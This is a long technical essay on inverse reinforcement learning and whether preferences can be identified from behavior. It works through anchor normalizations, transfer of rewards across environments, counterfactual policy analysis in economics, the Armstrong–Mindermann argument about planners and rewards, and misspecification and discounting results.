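A normalization removes the remaining freedom by assumption. Economists traditionally choose one action in each state, called the anchor, and assume that its reward is known. This adds the n missing restrictions. Magnac and Thesmar showed that these restrictions determine all the other rewards, given the transitions, the discount factor and the distribution of the noise.

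Kang's proof also shows how to calculate them. For the anchor action, the earlier equation for r contains only one unknown function, V. Suppose the modeler assumes that L earns zero in both states of the city example. Then in state 1,

V(1) = −log 0.269 + 0.9 × V(1)

so V(1) is 13.13. The equation for state 2 gives the same value, and the reward for R comes out as 1 in both states.

Suppose the modeler had instead assumed that staying put earns zero. This sounds at least as natural, and many economic models set the payoff of doing nothing or keeping the status quo to zero. The result is the last row of the table, where moving to the city earns 10 and moving back loses 10. Both assumptions fit the same choices perfectly, so the choices give no reason to prefer either.

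Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor makes the estimated rewards wrong even when the fit is perfect. Their warning matters more here, because the anchor excludes no behavior and so we can never tell from behavior that it is wrong. The model can represent the choices of both the person who enjoys choosing the city and the person who enjoys living there, but it assigns them the same reward.

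*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows a broader class of assumptions, in which the modeler fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. For example, requiring the rewards in each state to add up to zero gives −0.5 for L and 0.5 for R. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with rewards that can change over time, and assumes either that they change only rarely or that they combine a small number of features. The modeler could also choose the reward with the fewest nonzero entries, but several rewards can tie. In the city example, every reward that fits has at least two nonzero entries, and six have exactly two. These six include the first, fourth and fifth rows of the table, which describe quite different people.

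Some normalizations have good support. If the anchor is replacing a bus engine, as in Kang's example, its payoff is the cost of a new engine, which the modeler can find in the company's invoices. The modeler would still have to convert dollars into units of noise. In medicine, a separate dataset might record how patients fared under the same doctors' usual treatment. If those outcomes measure the reward the doctors are pursuing, their average in each state can supply the missing number. In both cases the support comes from information about the payoffs themselves, and the modeler could be wrong to assume that the company cares only about money or the doctors only about outcomes.

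A normalization is also harmless when the conclusion doesn't depend on it. An analyst can use any row of the table to compare always choosing the city with always choosing the country in the same environment, because the difference is 10 in every row. But if the analyst wants to know whether the person likes moving, the answer is 10, −0.8 or 0, depending on the row. To find out, the analyst would have to watch the person in a different environment or ask them.

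## Whether the recovered reward still predicts when the environment changes

Economists have long used changes of environment to test whether a model explains behavior or merely describes it. The idea goes back to a 1976 critique by Robert Lucas. Economists at the time fitted models to past data and used them to predict the effects of new government policies. Lucas objected that such models consist of people's decision rules, which people choose to suit the policies they live under. In a passage that Cao and colleagues quote, he concludes that a change in policy "will systematically alter the structure of econometric models."

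*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades. Past records show how investors trade without the tax. To predict how they would trade with it, we have to know what they want from trading.

Cao and colleagues apply the same argument to inverse reinforcement learning. A demonstrator who plans ahead will act differently if the same actions start leading to different states, so we shouldn't expect the old policy to carry over, but the reward might. A modeler can keep the fitted reward, put in the new transition probabilities and solve the soft Bellman equations again. If the new forecast is right where the old policy would have been wrong, the reward is more than a summary of past choices.

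### What the guarantee leaves out

The minimax theorem doesn't cover this step, because its guarantee holds only for the observed feature averages and the known environment.

Suppose roadworks close the middle one of the traveler's three routes, the one with a single stretch of highway. With the old weight of 0.834, the MCE model now gives the two-stretch route a probability of 0.841. Before the closure, three quite different travelers had this weight, and the model's expected loss was 0.901 nats for each of them. They respond to the closure differently:

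| Traveler | Takes the two-stretch route | Weight after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses by the soft-optimal rule | 0.841 | 0.834 |
| Drives his mother to the clinic every fourth morning | 0.75 | 0.549 |
| Tosses a coin between the first two routes on her phone | 0.5 | 0 |

The coin tosser's phone now lists the two remaining routes, so she takes each half the time. The model's expected loss for her rises to 1.007 nats, although a forecast of equal chances would have a loss of only 0.693. Closing one road therefore distinguishes three people for whom the model's score had been the same.

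### Two offices exchange their properties

In this example, the choice of route to work has no later consequences. When choices do have later consequences, rewards that fit the same behavior can lead to very different predictions about a new environment.

Suppose that, for the person who decides each year whether to live in the country or the city, L and R are rental offices. L rents out only country cottages, and R only city apartments. One client likes dealing with R, which gives her a reward of 1, and doesn't care where she lives. Another dislikes dealing with R, which gives him −0.8, but he gets 2 from each year he starts in the city. Both choose R with probability 0.731.

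Now suppose the offices swap the homes they let, so that L leads to the city and R to the country. The client who likes office R has no reason to change, and she still chooses it with probability 0.731. For the client who likes the city, R's immediate reward is still 0.8 lower than L's, and the year that follows is now worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 less as well. His log odds of choosing R are therefore −2.6, which gives a probability of 0.069. If both offices instead let homes in the same place, the later rewards are equal, and the probability of choosing R is 0.731 for her and 0.310 for him.

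All five of the rewards that fitted the original choices make predictions about these changes:

| Reward | Original environment | Offices exchange properties | Both lead to the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| R earns 1, L earns 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Shaped with h = (0, −2) | 0.731 | 0.069 | 0.310 |
| Log-policy reward | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Only the current state matters | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.500 |
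| Staying put earns 0 | 0.731 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The predictions depend on what the modeler holds fixed. Each reward in the table belongs to a state and an action, so the shaped reward still includes the expected change that the modeler computed from the old destinations. In the last row, choosing office R in the country still earns 10, even though R no longer leads to the city.

The modeler could instead attach the shaping term to the state the person actually reaches. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this kind of shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities are. This version of the shaped reward also predicts 0.731 after the exchange. But we can't tell from the original choices which version is right,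 because office R and the city always came together.

### Predictions that don't depend on the choice of reward

For some changes to the environment, every reward that fits the old behavior predicts the same new behavior. Economists then call the counterfactual identified, even if the reward is not. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives the conditions under which this happens.

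The most useful case is a change that adds a known amount to the reward. Suppose the government gives people a payment worth 1 for each year in which they choose L. L and R are then equally good in the long run, so the person chooses each with probability 0.5. All five rewards in the table give this prediction. If two rewards differ only by potential shaping, adding the same payment to both doesn't change the difference, so they still imply the same policy. When the destinations change, the difference is usually no longer a shaping term, and the two rewards can imply different policies. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit two pairs of economists, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and Norets and Tang, with proving in 2014 that behavior under changed dynamics is generally not identified.

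The modeler has to express the payment in the same units as the reward, which is one reason children's wages were so useful to Todd and Wolpin.

Removing an action is also safe if the remaining actions still lead where they did before. The condition for adding an action is much stricter. Broadly, the new action's reward and transitions must both be combinations of the existing actions' rewards and transitions.

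Predictions about percentage changes are usually not safe, although these changes sound similar to fixed payments. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm that decides each year whether to operate in a market. The firm pays 9 to enter and 5.5 a year in fixed costs, and it gets 10 for its assets when it leaves. An analyst who knows only the firm's choices and operating profits can't recover all three numbers, so economists usually set one of them to zero. Setting either the exit payment or the fixed costs to zero gives a model that fits the choices perfectly. The first model implies that the firm receives 0.5 for entering, and the second implies an entry cost of 113.5 and an exit payment of 120.

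Without a subsidy, the firm enters with probability 73.0 percent when demand is low. The models predict the following entry rates with a subsidy:

| Subsidy | True model | Exit payment set to zero | Fixed costs set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for entering | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| 10 percent of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The true entry cost is 9, so these are really the same subsidy. But in the model with no exit payment, the entry cost is −0.5, so taking 10 percent off it makes entry less attractive, as a tax would. For a firm that is outside the market when demand is low, the percentage subsidy actually raises long-run value by 5.5, but the two wrong models predict a loss of 0.3 and a gain of 89.8.

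Knowing about the payoffs can also let an analyst use the recovered reward to predict behavior after some changes in dynamics. When Kalouptsidi and colleagues change how demand moves from year to year, all three models predict that entry at low demand rises to 87.0 percent. The analyst here knows how demand affects operating profits and correctly assumes that it doesn't affect the other costs.

The same problem arises with real data. In a model of American farmers who decide each year whether to plant crops, an earlier study had set the unknown switching payoffs for leaving land unplanted to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead used land prices as a measure of long-run value and found that assumption inconsistent with the data. The estimated cost of replanting a field that had crops the year before rose from $722 to $1,229 an acre. Both versions predict the same long-run response to crop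 returns but responses in opposite directions to a fertilizer tax.

A correct prediction about a fixed payment doesn't favor any one of the rewards that fit the demonstrator's behavior over the others. It can still support the whole set, since the demonstrator might have responded in a way that none of them predicted.

### Bounds on an export subsidy

When the rewards that fit the choices give different predictions, one can still calculate how far apart those predictions are. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, compute the lowest and highest predictions among all rewards that fit the choices and meet some mild restrictions. In a simulated market, for example, mild restrictions were enough for them to conclude that a 20 percent entry subsidy would not increase the share of time a firm spends in the market.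 The subsidy encourages firms to enter, but it also encourages them to leave, because it makes coming back cheaper.

They use the method to reexamine a 2007 study of export subsidies by Das, Roberts and Tybout. The data cover 64 Colombian producers of knitted fabric from 1981 to 1991, which each decided every year whether to export. Das and colleagues compared subsidies of 2 percent of export revenue, 28 percent of the fixed costs of exporting, and 25 percent of entry costs, the costs of starting to export. They found that the revenue subsidy brought in the most export revenue per peso spent, followed by the fixed-cost subsidy and the entry-cost subsidy. But they had assumed that firms get nothing when they stop exporting, and that fixed costs and entry costs don't vary with conditions such as the exchange rate.

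Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues start with weaker assumptions. They assume that fixed and entry costs are not negative, and that they can estimate operating profits separately. Next they add that entry is a sensible investment: it costs at least as much as the first year's profit but no more than the profits a firm can expect in the long run. Finally, they add that a firm's payoff from leaving doesn't vary with market conditions. The estimated gains in export revenue per peso are:

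| Assumptions | Revenue subsidy | Fixed-cost subsidy | Entry-cost subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs are not negative | 15.1 | 11.6 to 17.1 | 6.1 to 13.2 |
| Entry is also a sensible investment | 15.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 7.9 to 12.9 |
| The payoff from leaving is also constant | 15.1 | 11.9 to 12.6 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate because it adds a known amount to observed revenues. It ranks first once the analyst assumes that entry is a sensible investment. The order of the other two depends on the final assumption, without which the entry-cost subsidy could outperform the fixed-cost one. On these estimates, it still couldn't outperform the revenue subsidy, although the paper's introduction suggests that it could.

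The final assumption, that the payoff from leaving is constant, matters because it rules out the possibility that firms with low export revenues gain the most from leaving. If they did, an entry subsidy would encourage weak exporters to enter and leave while strong ones stayed, so each peso of subsidy would bring in more exports.

The ranking is also less certain than the table suggests, because there are only 64 firms. Even if all the assumptions hold, the 90 percent confidence intervals are 13.5 to 18.0 for the revenue subsidy, 11.0 to 13.7 for the fixed-cost subsidy and 5.0 to 13.6 for the entry-cost subsidy.

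An official choosing a subsidy may need only these bounds. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues place their work in a tradition that goes back to Jacob Marschak, who advised economists in 1953 to answer well-posed questions with as few assumptions as possible. This is good advice for policy, but it also means that economists can make a useful prediction about a new policy without knowing the firms' payoffs.

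### Watching the same preferences in two environments

A modeler who wants the reward itself can observe demonstrators with the same reward in two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that observing both determines the reward up to a constant if the transitions or the discount factors differ in the right way.

The rental offices show how this works. Let a be the immediate advantage of choosing R over L, and let b be the advantage of starting a year in the city rather than the country. The log odds of R are a + 0.9b before the exchange and a − 0.9b after it. If a client chooses R with probability 0.731 before and 0.069 after, then

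a + 0.9b = 1

a − 0.9b = −2.6

so a = −0.8 and b = 2. This is the client who dislikes office R but likes the city. If the probability had stayed at 0.731, the answer would have been a = 1 and b = 0.

The calculation assumes that the client's tastes stayed the same and that he knows about the exchange. If he didn't know, he would keep choosing R with probability 0.731, and the modeler would wrongly conclude that he doesn't care about the city.

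Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. The modeler combines the transition probabilities and discount factors into one matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent rows. With n states, the policies observed in the two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, observing the demonstrator's policy at two levels of random slipping was enough, as was observing policies with two different discount factors.

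But some rewards can't be recovered from any number of environments. If the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather, a bonus for every sunny day can't affect anyone's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that in that case behavior never fully identifies the reward, even up to a constant.

One can often predict behavior in a new environment without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits two environments also gives the right policy in a third exactly when observing a demonstrator in the third would not rule out any of those rewards. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The reward recovered from four demonstrators acting under different wind patterns led to the right behavior under a new pattern, although it still differed from the true reward. They also simulated a firm's investment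 decisions at two low levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04. The recovered reward predicted the firm's behavior at a level of 0.6, even though it was not the only reward that fit the data.

### When the data are finite

These theorems assume that the modeler knows the policies exactly. With finite data, two environments can pass the rank test and still be too similar to help.

Suppose the rental offices exchange only one property in a hundred, so that R leads to the country 1 percent of the time and L leads to the city 1 percent of the time. The log odds of R are then a + 0.882b. With perfect data, the modeler could solve for a and b. But the client who likes the city now chooses R with probability 0.724 instead of 0.731, and detecting such a small change takes many observations. With 1,000 choices from each environment, the standard error of b is about 5.6, so the estimate is useless when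 the true value is 2. After a complete exchange, the standard error would be 0.08.

Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward when the equations are close to redundant. Rolland and colleagues make a similar point about estimated transition probabilities and calculate how large a margin the rank test needs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the rank condition can't guarantee transfer when the modeler has only demonstrations. They replace it with a measure of how much the environments differ.

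The modeler will therefore learn more by choosing the environments deliberately. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that this lets the modeler recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues this active approach. The approach is easier to apply to robots than to people, because a modeler can't change people's environments, such as the cities they live in, to study their choices.

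### An ant with two disabled legs

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine ran the best-known experiment on transfer in 2018, when they introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Their method trains a neural network to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from a learner's, while training the learner to make the two indistinguishable. The network has one part for a reward that depends only on the state and another for potential shaping, to keep the shaping out of the reward.

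The demonstrator was a simulated four-legged "ant" that could run. After recovering a reward from its behavior, the researchers disabled and shrank two of its legs, then trained the damaged ant on that reward. It learned to turn its body and crawl forward, which the original ant had never done. A reward that could depend on actions as well as states transferred much less well. This makes sense because such a reward can favor the leg movements the demonstrator used, much as the log-policy reward favors its usual choices, and those movements are little help when two of the legs no longer work.

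The experiment was an early sign that a recovered reward could produce new behavior suited to a new body. But its success depended on assuming that the reward depends only on the state, which was reasonable for an ant whose task was to move forward. For the rental offices, the same assumption implies that clients will choose R with probability 0.269 after the exchange. That is right for someone who cares only about where they live but badly wrong for the client who likes office R.

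Cao and colleagues later corrected the theory behind the method. Fu and colleagues had given conditions under which a state-only reward is unique, including that all the states be linked, but they had not stated precisely what role the actions play, and on some readings the conditions are not sufficient. Suppose a demonstrator has only one action, which can lead by chance to any state. The states are all linked, but the demonstrator's behavior reveals nothing about the reward because there is never a choice. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition, and they extend the simpler linking test to environments with chance events, provided that the actions differ enough in where they can lead.

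### A preference or a more robust predictor?

Someone who holds the forecast reading can accept all these results. They could play the forecasting game in two environments at once, requiring the model to match the feature totals summed over both. The weights would again be multipliers on a constraint, now shared by the two environments, and the model would have a worst-case guarantee for the combined loss. On this view, the modeler has only built a more robust predictor.

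The forecasting theorem gives no reason to expect that weights fitted separately in two environments will agree. The theorem is consistent with the coin tosser's weight dropping from 0.834 to 0 when a road closes. If the weights do agree, and the demonstrator's behavior has changed as they predict, then something about the demonstrator has probably stayed the same, and a stable preference is a good explanation. Successful transfer is therefore much better evidence for the structural reading than a low log loss in one environment.

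The test is informative only if the reward predicts something that the old policy doesn't. Suppose a client goes to office R out of habit and never thinks about where it leads. The reward of 1 for choosing R predicts correctly that this client will still choose R with probability 0.731 after the exchange, but so does copying the old policy. Predicting that the probability will fall to 0.069 would be more impressive. Todd and Wolpin's forecast for the Mexican school subsidy was of this more demanding kind.

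Even then, the reward may be wrong in ways that the new environment doesn't reveal, as in the windy grid. An interpretationist could reply that each informative environment rules out more rewards, so those that remain have more in common. But on that view, there would still be no fact about whether someone enjoys sunny days if the weather never affects their choices.

The stable cause also need not be the demonstrator's own preference. Suppose a driver always follows a phone that picks the fastest route. A negative weight on minutes would predict the driver's turns in almost any city. It would describe a real cause of those turns, which is how the phone ranks routes, but the driver might happily take a prettier road that adds ten minutes. Testing in more cities would only confirm the weight on minutes. To find out what the driver prefers, one would have to observe the driver choosing routes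 without the phone.

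## Whether preferences can be separated from mistakes and beliefs

Even a driver who picks every turn himself, without the phone, may not reveal what he likes by how he drives. He may forget that a road exists, expect traffic that isn't there, or keep putting off a trip he cares about. The MCE model assumes that the demonstrator knows the environment and that his mistakes become rarer the more reward they lose, with no other pattern. (The structural reading treats the same departures as unseen reasons instead of mistakes, but gives them the same form.) If his mistakes follow another pattern, fitting the model makes that pattern part of the recovered reward.

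On the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a simulation of this problem. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working carries a penalty of 1, finishing earns an unknown reward, and finishing earlier is slightly better. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. The simulated person waits until the last possible day, as people often do with tasks that matter to them.

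Steinhardt and Evans estimated the reward from these daily choices. Under a model whose only error was softmax noise, six days of waiting made it almost certain that the reward was below 1, which would mean that the person doesn't care enough about the paper to write it. Once the person did the work, the estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because the model could fit the whole sequence only as very noisy behavior. Under a second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to favor whatever is immediate), the waiting never made it nearly certain that the person didn't care enough to write it.

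A better account of someone's mistakes can therefore give a better estimate of what they care about. But the modeler has to find out which account is right, and it's not obvious that they can do this from behavior.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone isn't enough to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes and beliefs. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. In the MCE model, for example, the planner is the set of soft Bellman equations. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to work out both p and R from it.

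Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, in which the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. Changing the environment was enough to distinguish the clients of the two rental offices, but it doesn't help here because the planner was already given in the calculation for the clients.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. They then use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever a helper does on the person's behalf, some compatible reward makes its shortfall from the best policy at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

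Chess makes the alternatives easier to picture. All of these players make the same moves:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks for strong moves, with some characteristic blunders |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that gives a move for every position |
| To make exactly these moves | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid exactly these moves | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
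| To lose | Confuses losing with winning, and so plays like someone who wants to win |

Nobody would take the last four descriptions seriously. The natural way to reject them is with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simple explanations.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. In the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of length halves the probability of a hypothesis before any data come in. The planner-reward pairs under discussion all predict the behavior perfectly, so only their complexity can make one more probable than another.

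The proof compares programs. Take the shortest program for any pair (p, R) that fits the behavior. Adding a brief instruction to apply p to R gives a program for the policy π, so π is at most slightly more complex than the pair. Now start from the shortest program for π. A few more lines turn it into a reward that pays 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other, together with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Writing K for complexity,

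K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a few lines ≤ K(p, R) + a few more lines

This holds for every pair that fits the behavior, including the true one. The same argument applies to the player who wants nothing and the player who wants to avoid the moves he makes.

The case of the player who wants to lose needs a separate argument. Given any pair of a planner p and a reward R, one can flip the sign of the reward and add an instruction to the planner to flip it back before planning. The new pair has the opposite reward, the same behavior and nearly the same complexity. A preference for simplicity therefore assigns about the same probability to a person's actual reward and its opposite.

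These results depend on the programming language. In a language where a single character stands for the true pair, that pair would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express operations such as flipping a sign or finding a maximum in a short program, as standard languages can. They also show that versions of the result hold when complexity includes running time. Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple doesn't help either, because no reward is simpler than zero and no planner is simpler than one that never looks ahead.

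They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and give several arguments for this but no proof. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias, for example how much more irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about a well-known puzzle in decision theory, they disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If behavior doesn't determine these judgments, a sensible pair contains information that the policy lacks.

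The conjecture could be wrong for some demonstrators. For example, the shortest program that plays like a strong chess engine is probably a search procedure with a rule for scoring positions. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as any other, but it would still only tie with the degenerate pairs and with its own opposite, so the main conclusion that simplicity can't single out the true reward doesn't depend on the conjecture.

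An interpretationist who takes Dennett's intentional stance can reject the idea that the player wants to lose, because the stance involves assuming that people are rational and so never attributing to them a goal they reliably work against. This rule is sensible, but it is an assumption about planners that the interpreter adds to the behavioral evidence. It also becomes less helpful as mistakes become more common, because the interpreter then has to decide which actions reflect what the person wants and which are mistakes.

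### What could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards a human is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few of these assumptions, combined with enough data, would determine the rest.

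Evidence about how a person decides could also help separate her preferences from her beliefs. In one example, a woman playing poker has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but her opponent is betting as though he has it. She calls. She may want his money and think she will win because the cards make his having that hand unlikely. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think she will lose because he is betting so confidently. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but each explains the call when combined with the right belief.

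We can't tell from her choice whether she wants the money, but we could tell from the procedure that produced it. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from the opponent's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know whether she wanted the money, provided that the variable labeled as her chance of winning represented it. The parts of a brain aren't labeled, so neuroscientists would have to establish what each one represents before they could use this kind of evidence.

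We could also watch her play when she knows her opponent's cards. If she still calls with the better hand, we would normally conclude that she wants the money. This is good evidence only because we assume she isn't trying to lose and failing at it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observers could tell in practice what she wants, but point out that observers already assume a lot when they do.

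### A shortcut that the demonstrator misses

An experiment on false or incomplete beliefs suggests how much a modest assumption can help. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) simulated people walking across a grid toward a pink or a yellow goal. Blocks of nine squares stand in the way. Some of these squares, called notches, are open and work as shortcuts, but some walkers treat every block as solid.

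In two of the three grids, walkers can reach the pink goal only through a notch. A walker who prefers pink but overlooks the notches goes to pink once and to yellow twice. Rane and colleagues first applied standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the walker knows the layout. It wrongly gave a high probability to her preferring yellow. When they estimated her beliefs about the layout together with her reward, they got the right answer. The two methods did about equally well for walkers who noticed the notches.

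A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a walker who thinks she can reach both goals picks her favorite 90 percent of the time. If she knows about the notches, the probability of one visit to pink and two to yellow is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 for a walker who prefers pink and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for one who prefers yellow, so the odds are nine to one in favor of yellow. If she doesn't know about the notches, only the first grid gives her a choice, and the probabilities are 0.9 for pink and 0.1 for yellow. An observer who starts with no opinion about her knowledge or tastes should add up the two cases for each color, which gives an 83 percent probability that she prefers pink.

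Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked them what each walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. In the difficult case, 70 percent correctly said pink, and at least 98 percent were right in the other three. Human judgments correlated more strongly with the method that estimated beliefs and rewards together (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), but these correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only four cases.

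However, the instructions gave participants an assumption about the planner, that each person always goes to the preferred goal if it seems accessible. If the calculation also included walkers who head for the goal they like less, and treated them as equally common, the probability that she prefers pink would fall from 83 percent to exactly 50. The experiment therefore fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Observers can separate beliefs from preferences once they know that people try to get what they want, but they can't learn that from behavior alone.

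### Which errors a model can tolerate

No modeler will ever have a perfect account of human planning, so it matters how accurate the account has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024) formalize this question in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let f be the modeler's assumed mapping from rewards to policies, and g the demonstrator's actual mapping. If the true reward is R\*, the modeler sees the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R\*).

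The model f is robust to g if every reward the modeler could find in this way is equivalent to the true one. "Equivalent" can mean that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or only that they have the same best policies. The definition also requires that f can account for any behavior that g produces, that f gives equivalent rewards when it is correct, and that f and g differ.

Skalse and Abate work out which errors three common models can tolerate: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and MCE. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator applies the softmax rule to what each action would be worth if all later choices were optimal, whereas an MCE demonstrator takes into account the randomness of its later choices.

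| Assumed model | Errors that never change the ranking of policies | Errors that never change the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | The wrong amount of noise | Any errors, if every action remains possible and the best actions remain the most likely |
| MCE | The wrong weight on entropy | No simple description |

Assuming the wrong weight on entropy is harmless in the MCE model because it only multiplies the reward by a constant. With any other error, the fitted reward would rank policies wrongly for some demonstrator. Failures to account for procrastination and overlooked shortcuts are such errors. The Boltzmann-rational model does better when the modeler only wants to know which action is best for the demonstrator. It still identifies that action when the demonstrator makes odd mistakes, as long as they take the best action more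 often than any other.

Mistakes about the discount factor are more serious. In the city example, suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 but the modeler thinks it is 0.89. The log odds of choosing R are 1, so the modeler needs weights that satisfy

(weight on choosing R) + 0.89 × (weight on living in the city) = 1

With a discount factor of 0.89, weights of 179 and −200 give 179 − 178 = 1, which favors the alternative to L. With the correct discount factor of 0.9, the same weights give 179 − 180 = −1, so the person would be better off choosing L. An error of 0.01 is therefore enough to reverse the apparent preference.

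Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen very generally. They measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where the distance is small only if optimizing one reward does little harm as measured by the other. Two rewards at a distance of 0.5 are almost unrelated. If the modeler has the discount factor even slightly wrong, the MCE model can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true if the modeler has the transition probabilities wrong.

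These are worst-case results, and the example depends on enormous weights, 179 and −200, that nearly cancel. If the modeler had good reason to rule out a weight larger than 5 on living in the city, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could move the log odds by at most 0.05. Rane and colleagues use a bound of similar form from Viano and colleagues. It limits the loss from ignoring the demonstrator's false picture of the environment to a multiple of the largest possible reward times the size of the error in that picture. With a discount factor of 0.9, the multiple is 90, so the bound is loose, but small errors do limited damage when rewards are modest.

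Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the policy itself, such as those from estimating it with a finite sample. They prove that no continuous behavior model is safe from these either. For example, the traveler would take the two-stretch route on 33.7 percent of mornings if his weight on highway stretches were 0.01, and on 33.0 percent if it were −0.01. His preferences are opposite in the two cases, but it would take thousands of mornings to tell them apart. This result is less worrying than it sounds, because it concerns people who hardly care either way, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such rewards are unlikely.

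Experimental evidence is also mixed. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that wrong behavior models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavior model from data instead of assuming it, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

### Impatience that changes over time

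All three models assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the weight on a reward by the same proportion. Behavioral scientists have found that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study how this affects reward inference.

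Their example is a gym membership, with k = 1. Buying it costs 1, exercising a step later costs 16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. But once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals.

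One reward can therefore lead to several kinds of behavior. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive person buys it, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she never buys it. A modeler who doesn't know which kind of person is choosing may conclude that someone who goes straight home doesn't care about fitness at all.

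Even if we know exactly how people discount, we may not be able to recover their preferences from their choices. Suppose two people can each have a drink tonight, and both say yes with probability 0.731. The first gets 1 from the drink and has no hangover. The second gets 11 but loses 20 the next morning. With k = 1, the hangover counts for half, so the drink is worth 11 − 10 = 1 to the second person too. If we instead gave the next morning a weight of 0.9, the drink would still be worth 1 to the first person, but 11 − 18 = −7 to the second. Someone who knew how both people discount, but saw only their choices, couldn't tell which of them would be better off staying sober by this more patient standard.

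Skalse and Abate prove that this is typical. Their theorem covers noisy versions of the resolute, naive and sophisticated person, in tasks that end after a limited number of steps and in which actions have some influence on later states. Every reward then has an alternative that produces the same behavior but different best policies under exponential discounting, unless the demonstrator's discounting from the present to the next step matches the exponential rate. This seriously limits what we can learn from people's impatient choices about what they would want if they were consistent.

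### Demonstrators who are still learning

Beliefs can also change during data collection. Suppose a newcomer to the city, who likes highways, tries each of the three routes to work ten times and then takes the two-stretch route every morning. The MCE weight is 0 after 30 mornings, 1.34 after 100, and 1.99 after 200. Her tastes haven't changed, but the weight rises because the model treats her early experiments as noise, and they make up a shrinking share of the data.

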